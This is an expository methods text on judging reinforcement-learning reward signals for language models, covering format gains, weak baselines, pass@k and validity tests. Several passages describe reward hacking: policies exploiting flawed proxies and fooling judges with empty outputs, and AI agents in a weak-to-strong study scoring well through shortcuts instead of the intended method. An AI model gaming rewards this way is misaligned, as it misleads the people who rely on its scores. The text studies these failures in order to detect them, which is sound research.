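### How the scoring rule changes the result

To score a written answer, an evaluation needs an *answer extractor*, a program that finds the final answer in the text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) ran several extractors on the same stored outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both models had answered 500 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The original model tended to end with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B", and the trained one with a boxed B.

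| Extractor | Where it looks for the answer | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero code | Only the last box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's own | A box or an explicit statement in the text | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math code | A box first, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu calls the difference between the first two rows, 20.8 points, the *format gain*. Over four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82 per cent of the gain came from format. When language models read a sample of the outputs instead, the figure was 77 per cent. Lyu's extractor can also miss answers, as the third row shows, because the untrained model sometimes just wrote out an option on a line of its own.

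These percentages cannot be used to correct published results, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks they were not written for. They also do not apply to every model. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both versions of each model boxed nearly every readable answer, and extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, format made up only 2.1 per cent of the gain outside mathematics. The Indic model had a large format gain in mathematics because its starting version often left out the box.

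A much smaller experiment shows the problem during training. An experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded correct answers inside a pair of answer tags. Accuracy rose from 10.0 to 27.0 per cent under a strict rule that counts only tagged answers, but only from 26.5 to 28.2 per cent under a more lenient rule that takes the last number in the text. The share of outputs with the tags grew from 41.7 to 89.0 per cent, which would have raised the strict score to about 21 per cent even if tagged answers had been no more accurate than before.

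In another run, the reward itself used the last number. Accuracy rose from 26.5 to 32.5 per cent when the model sampled its outputs at random and the same rule scored them, but fell from 46 to 32 per cent when the model always chose the most likely token and a language model read the answers. Each condition had one seed and the second test had 50 problems, so the fall amounts to seven problems and could be chance. The experiment is better evidence that scoring rules can disagree than that one reward works better than another.

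Scores can also rise because a model stops leaving questions blank. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. The number of factual questions without an answer fell from 2,492 to 63. On questions that both models attempted, accuracy was 17.4 per cent for the first and 17.1 for the second. A test that treats a blank as a wrong answer would reward the extra guesses. (A version trained only by imitation left 76 blank, so reinforcement learning was not needed for the change.)

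### Weak baselines

A gain can look large because the starting score was measured too low. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3 per cent for the same model with standardised settings.

In their 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu collected discrepancies of this kind from seven widely discussed papers. Most of the papers gave starting scores well below the official or standardised ones, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. The causes they suspected include poor prompts, unsuitable sampling settings, short output limits and parsers that missed answers.

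If the scores Shao and colleagues reported after training are right, a baseline of 64.3 reduces the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct labels from 29.1 to 14.2. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues replied that they could not check this because, to their knowledge, the trained models were not public. Their comparison shows that the size of the gains is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the gains are false.

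The signal-specific gain avoids part of this problem because the untrained score cancels out, so the gain for correct labels is 7.7 points whichever baseline is right. It still includes a format effect if the model learns the format better from one reward than from the other.

Where trained models were public, researchers could test them again. The table covers three models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which Hochlehnert and colleagues measured at 28.7 per cent on AIME 2024:

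| Model | Published score (%) | Hochlehnert and colleagues (%) | Tu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's apparent gain of 18 points shrinks to 1 or 2. With only 30 questions, scores varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so one lucky run can be mistaken for a better method. DeepScaleR, a model that shares its name with the problem collection, kept a gain of more than 8 points and was the only model built on this starting point to improve robustly across benchmarks. Some corrections raise the score. Tu and colleagues measured one Nemotron model at 85.7 per cent on AMC 2023, above the published 79.3.

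Gains from reinforcement learning on base models held up better. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3 per cent to between 76.5 and 79.4 per cent. On AIME 2025, however, the trained models scored between 7.8 and 10.7 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such results as overfitting to older benchmarks.

### Pass@k and what the base model could already solve

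Suppose a gain survives all these checks. It may still be *elicitation*, in which an ability the model already has appears more often, rather than a new ability. Researchers try to tell them apart by giving the untrained model many attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

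A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers draw *n* outputs, count *c* correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outputs from *n*. With one correct output in ten, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50 per cent.

On a benchmark of two problems, a base model might solve the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. Training could then raise the first rate to 90 per cent and lower the second to zero.

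| Attempts (*k*) | Base model, first problem (%) | Base model, second problem (%) | Base model, average (%) | Trained model, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 45.0 |
| 8 | 83.2 | 14.9 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| 64 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 86.3 | 50.0 |
| 256 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 50.0 |

The trained model is four times as accurate on one attempt, but it can now solve only half the problems.

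*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models at small *k* but worse at large *k*, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

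One objection is that many attempts give a model many chances to guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would score 22.6 per cent at *k* = 256. Tu and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues that counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and the reasoning is valid. RLVR often shows larger gains by that measure. Using this measure requires judging the reasoning, which brings back the problems of an imperfect judge.

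The dispute also depends on what "already present" means. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so a solution can be present in principle and never appear in practice. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.02 per cent. If training makes each step 95 per cent reliable, the model succeeds on 36 per cent of first attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

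Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of diversity in their pass@k tests, but they tested only up to *k* = 10, and some of their results fit the elicitation account well. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model was 9.0 points at one attempt and 0.2 at ten. For S1.1-7B, which was trained to imitate the reasoning traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the lead grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points. Imitation can supply solutions that a model would not have found itself, whereas reinforcement learning has to start from something the model produces.

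*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from that limit and argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can increase the number of problems a model is able to solve. It tests whether the model can solve previously unsolved problems with the same large number of attempts.

Other results support the same conclusion. Tu and colleagues describe *ProRL*, a long training procedure with periodic resets. Its developers report that it finds solutions that sampling from the base model does not, mostly on tasks where the base model was weak. He and colleagues gave extra reward to unlikely correct proofs, which improved theorem proving when the model had many attempts. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training with correct rewards on newly generated arithmetic took a model past its base model's limit. So Yue's finding often holds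 for standard training but does not apply to all reinforcement learning.

### What elicitation is worth

For many uses, elicitation is the gain a developer wants. A person who asks for a diagnosis or a tax calculation needs the first answer to be right and can't pick the one correct answer out of 256. That person would prefer the trained model in the two-problem example. A developer with a reliable verifier, such as a proof checker, might prefer the base model, because the checker can find the rare correct answer.

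If training only brings out an ability the model already had, the higher score is weaker evidence that the signal taught it something, because a different prompt, a few worked examples or even random rewards may do the same. The evidence is stronger if the model starts solving problems that it never solved in thousands of attempts before training, under any reasonable prompt, and a control model trained with random rewards still doesn't solve them. In that case, the correct signal probably contributed something the model lacked.

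### What a test set has to establish

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies construct validity to benchmarks. People care whether a model can do mathematics, not whether it does well on one set of problems, so any analysis should treat the score and the capability as separate quantities.

Kearns finds a fault in each of the two usual statistical approaches. Latent factor models, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores, leave out the effect of a language model's size, so the "ability" they estimate often just reflects size. Models based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, don't account for measurement error and fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. The thesis combines the two approaches in a model that uses size to help predict a language model's capabilities, and those capabilities to predict its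 scores, while allowing for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this combined model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach.

To support a claim about training, a gain should appear on several tests of the same ability and exceed their measurement error. Kearns expects the errors of individual benchmarks to average out over many measurements, which requires the errors to be independent. In Lyu's study, format accounted for between 81 and 84 per cent of the gain on each of the three benchmarks because the same extractors scored all three. Adding a fourth benchmark with those extractors would have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

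The tests also have to differ from the training problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on a benchmark's training set scored nearly as high on its test set as models trained on the test set itself. But the same methods did poorly when the researchers changed the distribution of problems, their difficulty or the facts they assumed. A small gap normally suggests that a model has learned something general, but here the training and test sets were evidently so alike that success on one almost guaranteed success on the other. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks that are hard enough to leave room for improvement, balanced across levels of difficulty, and varied enough to show whether an ability survives a change in the problems.

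## How to test sufficiency and validity separately

An experimenter can test whether a signal is sufficient by comparing models trained on different signals, and whether it is valid by comparing its scores with more trustworthy scores for the same outputs. The same training runs can supply the data for both comparisons.

### A procedure for sufficiency

1. Before training, fix the outcome measure, the model, the algorithm, the training budget and the smallest gain that would count.
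2. Train otherwise identical models on random rewards, a reward for format alone, the signal under test and, where an answer key exists, correct labels. Keep the untrained model for comparison.
3. Repeat each of these arms with several random seeds and in more than one model family.
4. Test all the models on fresh questions, with the same prompt, sampling settings and answer extractor.
5. Report the mean gain for each arm and the mean difference between arms, each with an interval.

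If the signal does no better than random rewards, the gain may come from the training procedure. If it does no better than the format reward, the model may only have learned to put its answer where the extractor can parse it. Random rewards can't replace the format arm, because they reward a badly formatted answer as often as a well-formatted one. If correct labels fail too, the problem is probably the model or the budget.

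Newly generated problems, or questions published after the model's training data was collected, are safer than questions held back from the training set, which are not fresh enough. When Chen and colleagues trained models on the test questions themselves, this gave a large advantage with imitation but almost none with reinforcement learning.

Sampling settings can change the result of a test. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines agents that play procedurally generated video games. On new levels, one agent scored 5.1 times as high as random play when it sampled its actions, but below random play when it always took its most probable action. An experimenter who chose the setting after seeing both scores could report either success or failure for the same agent.

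Repeating a run can reverse its result. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe a pilot run in which an extra reward for progress made a theorem-proving model learn 2.4 times as fast. When they ran the same configuration again, the extra reward slowed learning. Over five seeds per condition, the model reached 90 per cent success in an average of 4.4 iterations with the extra reward and 7.0 without it, so the reward made learning about 1.6 times as fast.

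The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. Mao and colleagues measured a mean gain of 26.8 points over eight random-reward runs. A rough calculation puts the 95 per cent interval at about 2 to 52 points, which is so wide that subtracting this mean from another arm's gain would show very little about the difference between the two arms.

Studies with only one run per arm often calculate an interval from the test questions. That interval reflects variation from the choice of questions but not variation between training runs, which can be much larger.

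### Subtracting the random-reward gain

To compare the signal-specific gains of a signal and of correct labels, an experimenter subtracts the random-reward gain from both:

adjusted share = (gain from the signal − gain from random rewards) / (gain from correct labels − gain from random rewards)

In the MATH-500 results of Shao and colleagues, majority votes added 27.1 points, or 93 per cent of the 29.1 points that correct labels added. Random rewards added 21.4 points. Subtracting these from both gains leaves 5.7 and 7.7 points, which lowers the share to 74 per cent.

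Developers can use the raw share to see how much accuracy the model would lose without an answer key, and researchers can use the adjusted share to see how well majority votes replace the information in the key.

The adjusted share is also much less certain, because it divides one small difference by another. If the random-reward gain had been 3 points lower, the share would have been 81 per cent, and if it had been 3 points higher, 57 per cent. It also depends on which control the experimenter subtracts and when training stops:

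| Gain subtracted from both arms | Majority-vote share after 150 steps (%) | Majority-vote share after 300 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 93 |
| Random rewards | 86 | 74 |
| Format reward | 74 | 87 |

An experimenter who chose the control after the runs finished could report either 74 or 87 per cent from the same results. It is better to choose the control and stopping point in advance, and to report the differences in points (here 5.7 and 7.7) alongside any percentage.

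Replacing coin flips with majority votes added 5.7 points, apart from chance variation, and measuring this difference between the two arms requires no special assumption. But attributing 21.4 of the 27.1 points to the procedure and only 5.7 to the votes assumes that the two effects add. They might not, because gains become harder as scores approach 100 per cent, and both rewards may bring out the same habit.

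The experimenter can check for the first problem by repeating the calculation with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which stretches the scale near 100 per cent. The two shares are then 91 and 72 per cent, so a ceiling on scores makes little difference here.

If the arms share a habit, the experimenter needs more training runs. One option is to give the model the habit first, through a better prompt or brief training on format, then start every arm from that model and measure what each signal adds. Another is to change the procedure, perhaps by making only one update per batch, until random rewards no longer help. If majority votes still add far more than 5.7 points, they can bring out the habit by themselves, and the subtraction understated their effect. If neither option is practical, the experimenter should report the arms separately and leave out the adjusted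 share.

### A procedure for validity

1. State the intended quality and choose an independent standard for it, such as a more thorough test suite or a panel of experts.
2. Save random samples of the policy's own outputs at the start of training, at several points during it and at the end.
3. Score those samples by the standard, without revealing the signal's verdicts to the assessors. Report separately how often the signal accepts bad outputs and how often it rejects good ones.
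4. Add constructed cases in which the intended quality and its surface cues disagree.
5. Keep the standard out of training, and do not use it to choose which model to keep.

A second language model is not necessarily independent of the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that their verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. An answer key or a larger test suite is preferable where one exists.

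The samples should come from several points in training because a judge's accuracy can drift as the policy changes. They should also cover easy and hard prompts. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier wrongly rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent on the easiest quarter. An overall average would hide how little credit the policy received on the problems where it had most to learn.

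Reporting a single error rate can be misleading. Li and Shi tested whether a model could act as its own critic and penalise itself for breaking rules. The critic caught every violation, and 94 per cent of the behaviour it flagged was a violation. Using the critic as a reward had almost no effect, whereas a fixed rule with the same penalties greatly reduced violations. Li and Shi attribute the critic's failure to a false-positive rate of about 6 per cent.

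That figure is the share of *flags* that were wrong, and the share of *good behaviour* that the critic flagged could be far higher. Suppose 90 of 100 actions are violations, and the critic catches all 90 and is right about 94 per cent of its flags. It then makes about 96 flags, so it wrongly flags about 6 of the 10 good actions. If only 10 of the 100 actions were violations, a critic with the same two rates would wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of the good ones. A policy that breaks rules nearly all the time could therefore be penalised for most of its rare good behaviour. This might explain the failure, but the paper does not give the rate needed to check.

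For the constructed cases, an experimenter can keep the quality fixed and change the surface, or do the reverse. Rewriting a correct answer in an equivalent form should not change its score, but Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of such rewrites. In another test they cite, a policy trained with a reward model that scores reasoning steps lost 43 per cent of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased.

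The reverse case is an output that looks right but has no content. Zhao and colleagues, whose results appear in the same survey, gave judges single symbols or generic openings instead of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 per cent of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6 per cent. When the researchers trained a policy with a susceptible judge, 94 per cent of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Such outputs would be very rare in a random sample from the untrained policy, so the experimenter has to construct them.

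### Why the evaluator must be separate

A higher reward on new problems does not by itself show that a model has gained the intended ability. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But the reward gave partial credit to programs that compiled without passing verification, so it could rise substantially even if no more programs passed. The paper therefore does not treat the reward curve as evidence of greater verification ability. The share of programs that pass verification would be a more direct measure.

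*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports a small experiment that tested each proxy separately from the policy trained on it. It first checked whether a competent player earned more from the proxy than a random player, and whether the proxy agreed with a graded score that favoured solving games quickly. In the word game Wordle, a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. A proxy that overvalued yellow tiles passed, with a correlation of 0.67, but one that rewarded only yellow tiles failed, with a correlation of −0.16.

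The experimenter then tried seven times to get a policy to exploit the flawed proxies through GRPO, but failed each time. With the proxy that overvalued yellow tiles, the share of games solved rose from 57.5 to 68.0 per cent. Exploiting that proxy earned so little extra reward that learning to play well was an easier way to increase the score.

A policy trained to imitate a tile-collecting script did exploit the reward. It solved 64.5 per cent of games, compared with 53.0 per cent for the model it started from, but it took longer, and its graded score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Measuring only the share of games solved would have made this look like an improvement. Deliberately training a policy to exploit the reward is a useful test of validity, because an ordinary training run may be too short to find the exploit.

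The experiment used one seed and a model with half a billion parameters. An earlier exploiting policy had also passed the checks but failed when the experimenter repeated the evaluation.

### A calibrated judge compared with four other arms

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) carried out much of both procedures in a single set of runs. They wanted to know whether a judge that never saw the answer key could train a model as well as the key itself. When a *calibrated* judge assigns outputs a 0.8 probability of being correct, for example, about 80 per cent of them are correct.

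Both of their judges used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same prompt. The conventional judge took its score from the probabilities of the next token, while the other had an extra component trained to make decisions. The experimenters adjusted both judges' probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then left them unchanged. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a variant of GRPO for 100 steps and tested it on MATH-500:

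| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Share of answer-key gain (%) | Share after subtracting random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | none | none | none |
| Random | 72.8 | 0.65 | 14 | 0 |
| Conventional judge | 75.5 | 3.35 | 71 | 66 |
| Calibrated decision judge | 76.8 | 4.65 | 98 | 98 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 4.75 | 100 | 100 |

Random rewards produced so little gain here that subtracting it hardly changes the results. The calibrated judge outperformed random rewards by 4.00 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.05 to 6.05.

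The random arm also helps test claims of new ability. After training with the calibrated judge, the model solved 31 problems that it had not solved in four attempts before. The model trained on random rewards also solved 25 such problems, so this count alone is weak evidence of new ability. The difference is clearer after subtracting the problems each model stopped solving, which were 15 for the judge-trained model and 22 for the random-reward model. The net gains were 16 and 3.

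To test validity, Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 outputs from each run against the answer key, without using the results in the reward. The average gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual accuracy was 0.074 for the calibrated decision judge and 0.141 for the conventional one. Throughout training, the calibrated judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit it.

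The judges therefore differed clearly in validity but not in sufficiency. Their policies differed by 1.30 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 3.10. One reason the sufficiency result is unclear is that in 57 per cent of the groups, the eight outputs were all correct or all incorrect, so a better ranking could not help.

The same judge was less valid on harder problems. On 1,758 problems that the untrained model solved at most three times in eight, the judge's average probability was 0.28, although only 17 per cent of the outputs were correct. It accepted 65 per cent of correct answers and 9 to 10 per cent of wrong ones. With partial credit for sound early steps, correct answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. That gap of 0.32 is about a third of the answer key's, and this variant of GRPO does not rescale it. After 50 steps the policy had gained 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 with the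 answer key, though the difference could be noise.

Several weaknesses limit the main result. Each arm was trained only once, and the intervals come from resampling the test problems, so they leave out the variation between training runs. The only policy was a small Qwen model. There was no format arm, and the judge's instructions counted a missing answer as incorrect, so part of the gain could come from learning to state an answer. The researchers' company, FuturixAI, built the judge. The design is still more informative than a comparison with the untrained model alone, and adding a few more seeds and a format arm would fix its main gaps.

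### Predicting how a policy could exploit each signal

Li and Shi designed five signals for theorem proving and, before training, recorded the easiest way a policy could exploit each one. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each signal with three seeds. The problems came from miniF2F, a set of competition-level theorems in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify step by step.

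| Signal | Result over three seeds |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid proof step | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| Credit for reducing the number of remaining goals | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| The same credit, but only if the whole proof succeeds | Kept proving theorems in all three, most consistently |
| A penalty for failed steps and nothing else | Collapsed to almost zero in all three |
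| A penalty for failed steps plus a credit | Collapsed in two, reached full success in one |

The easiest way to avoid a penalty for failed steps is to attempt nothing, and the penalty-only runs ended that way. Li and Shi also considered the credit for any valid step exploitable, since a policy could collect it with steps that make no progress, but that signal did not cause a collapse. Researchers can predict in writing where a signal is invalid, but they have to train a given policy to find out whether it will exploit the weakness within a given budget.

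Making the prediction in advance prevents the experimenter from inventing an explanation after a run fails. It also gives the experimenter something specific to look for in the outputs when testing validity, such as valid steps that don't bring a proof closer to completion.

Three seeds are few for outcomes as erratic as these. If a signal caused a collapse in 30 per cent of runs, there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing no collapse in three runs. The sweep also had no random-reward arm, so it does not measure how much of the gain was specific to each signal that worked. A coding agent planned the work, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction, which makes an independent repeat more valuable.

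### When there is no answer key

For an essay or a research plan, the independent standard will often be a panel of experts. The experts should rate outputs from all the arms in random order, without knowing which signal trained the model or what score the judge gave. The same ratings can then serve both tests. Comparing the average ratings across arms tests sufficiency, and comparing each output's rating with the judge's score tests validity.

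Disagreement among experts limits how valid a judge can appear. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, even a judge that perfectly measured what the experts have in common would correlate with a single expert at only √0.5, or 0.71. Averaging four experts raises the reliability of the ratings to 0.8 and the limit to 0.89. But averaging reduces only independent errors. If all the experts prefer confident prose, the average rating will favor it too, so the panel also needs constructed cases in which a confident answer is wrong.

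Sometimes the real outcome eventually becomes known. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a software change either lasts through a year of use or has to be replaced. A policy can't pass such a test with persuasive writing alone, but many other factors can affect the result, and it may arrive long after the policy has changed.

Selection is another difficulty, because a laboratory that carries out only the research plans its judge scored highly never discovers which good plans the judge rejected. It would also need to carry out a random sample of low-scoring plans, at least where that is cheap and safe. To test sufficiency, it could randomly assign projects to plans from the different arms and compare the results.

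Researchers can also rehearse the problem on a task that does have an answer key by hiding the key during training. Burns and colleagues introduced a design of this kind in 2023, with a small model in the role of a supervisor who knows less than the model it trains. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the three models involved. The experimenters train a small *weak supervisor* on correct labels, a large *student* on labels from the weak supervisor, and another copy of the large model on correct labels, which provides the *ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

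PGR = (student's performance − weak supervisor's performance) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's performance)

If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The student has outperformed the supervisor even though the supervisor's labels were often wrong, so this is another case where an imperfect signal is sufficient for a gain.

A high PGR does not prove that the weak labels caused the gain. Suppose the large model already scores 70 per cent with a good prompt and no training. In that case, the weak labels added only 2 of the 10 points between that score and the ceiling. PGR is calculated like the adjusted share, except that it subtracts the weak supervisor's score instead of a control run's score. An experimenter therefore needs to add a control arm without the weak labels' information, such as a student trained on shuffled labels.

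Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran into this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion, on tasks that involved choosing between two answers or checking a solution. Two of the researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences. A team of AI agents, which could try methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, reached 0.97.

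On the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak labels. In mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually right. A high PGR obtained this way would not show whether weak supervision works. Wen and colleagues therefore developed methods only on the chat data, where they thought such shortcuts were harder to find.

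One of the two methods they transferred helped on both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough. A PGR from a rehearsal applies to the models and task in that rehearsal, and the design can't test the separate assumption that it also holds where no answer key exists.

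### What to report

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a reporting protocol based on problems they found in the literature. Its main items fit the two procedures closely:

| What to report | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Results with random and format rewards | Whether the gain needs the information in the signal |
| More than one model family, and several seeds or a measure of variance | How widely and reliably the signal works |
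| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a contamination test | Whether the model could have recalled the answers |
| Pass@*k* alongside pass@1, and results for each problem | Whether an average hides lost abilities |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best one | Whether the gain lasted |
| False positives and false negatives on the policy's outputs, at the start and end of training | Whether the signal stayed valid |
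| Deliberate attempts to fool a model used as a verifier | Whether it has exploitable errors |
| A trusted reward recorded beside the training reward | When the two begin to diverge |
| The verifier's version and settings, and separately those of the evaluation | Whether training and testing share the same faults |
| For majority votes, the accuracy of the rewards as well as the labels | How often the policy received the right reward |

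Researchers following the protocol should also avoid treating a policy's entropy as a sign that training is healthy. The protocol does not specify a number of seeds or require researchers to fix their main comparison in advance, which Zhang did in the study of leaky unit tests. Adding these two requirements would make it harder to mistake a lucky run for an effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor meet most of the validity items but miss several sufficiency items, including a second model family and a format reward.

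### What each pattern of results supports

The conclusions in this table require enough seeds to tell the arms apart. "Controls" means the random and format rewards, and "the standard" is the independent measure of quality.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The signal and random rewards produce similar gains | The procedure was sufficient for the gain. There is no evidence that the information in the signal helped, and the gain is no evidence of validity. |
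| The signal beats random rewards but only matches the format reward | The signal may have taught nothing beyond format. |
| The signal beats both controls on fresh questions | The information in the signal contributed to the gain, for this model and budget. Its validity still needs its own test. |
| The signal beats both controls in only one model family | It is sufficient for that family, with no basis for a general claim. |
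| One run does very well, but the average does not improve | The signal is not reliably sufficient. Someone with a trusted measure could still select the good model. |
| Scores rise on an old benchmark but not on fresh questions | The model does better on that benchmark. Contamination or a narrow skill could explain it. |
| The signal beats both controls, but the standard reveals many errors | The signal is sufficient despite limited validity. A longer run or another policy might exploit the errors. |
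| The signal agrees with the standard, but neither it nor correct labels produce a gain | The signal is valid but insufficient, and the model, the problems or the budget are the likely reason. |
| The signal agrees with the standard overall and correct labels work, but the signal does not | The signal may separate outputs too weakly within a group, even though it ranks a varied sample well. |
| The reward rises while scores on the standard fall | The policy is probably exploiting errors, and the signal is no longer valid for its outputs. |
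| The signal matches correct labels, beats both controls and agrees with the standard throughout training | The signal is both sufficient and valid for this model, budget and kind of output. |
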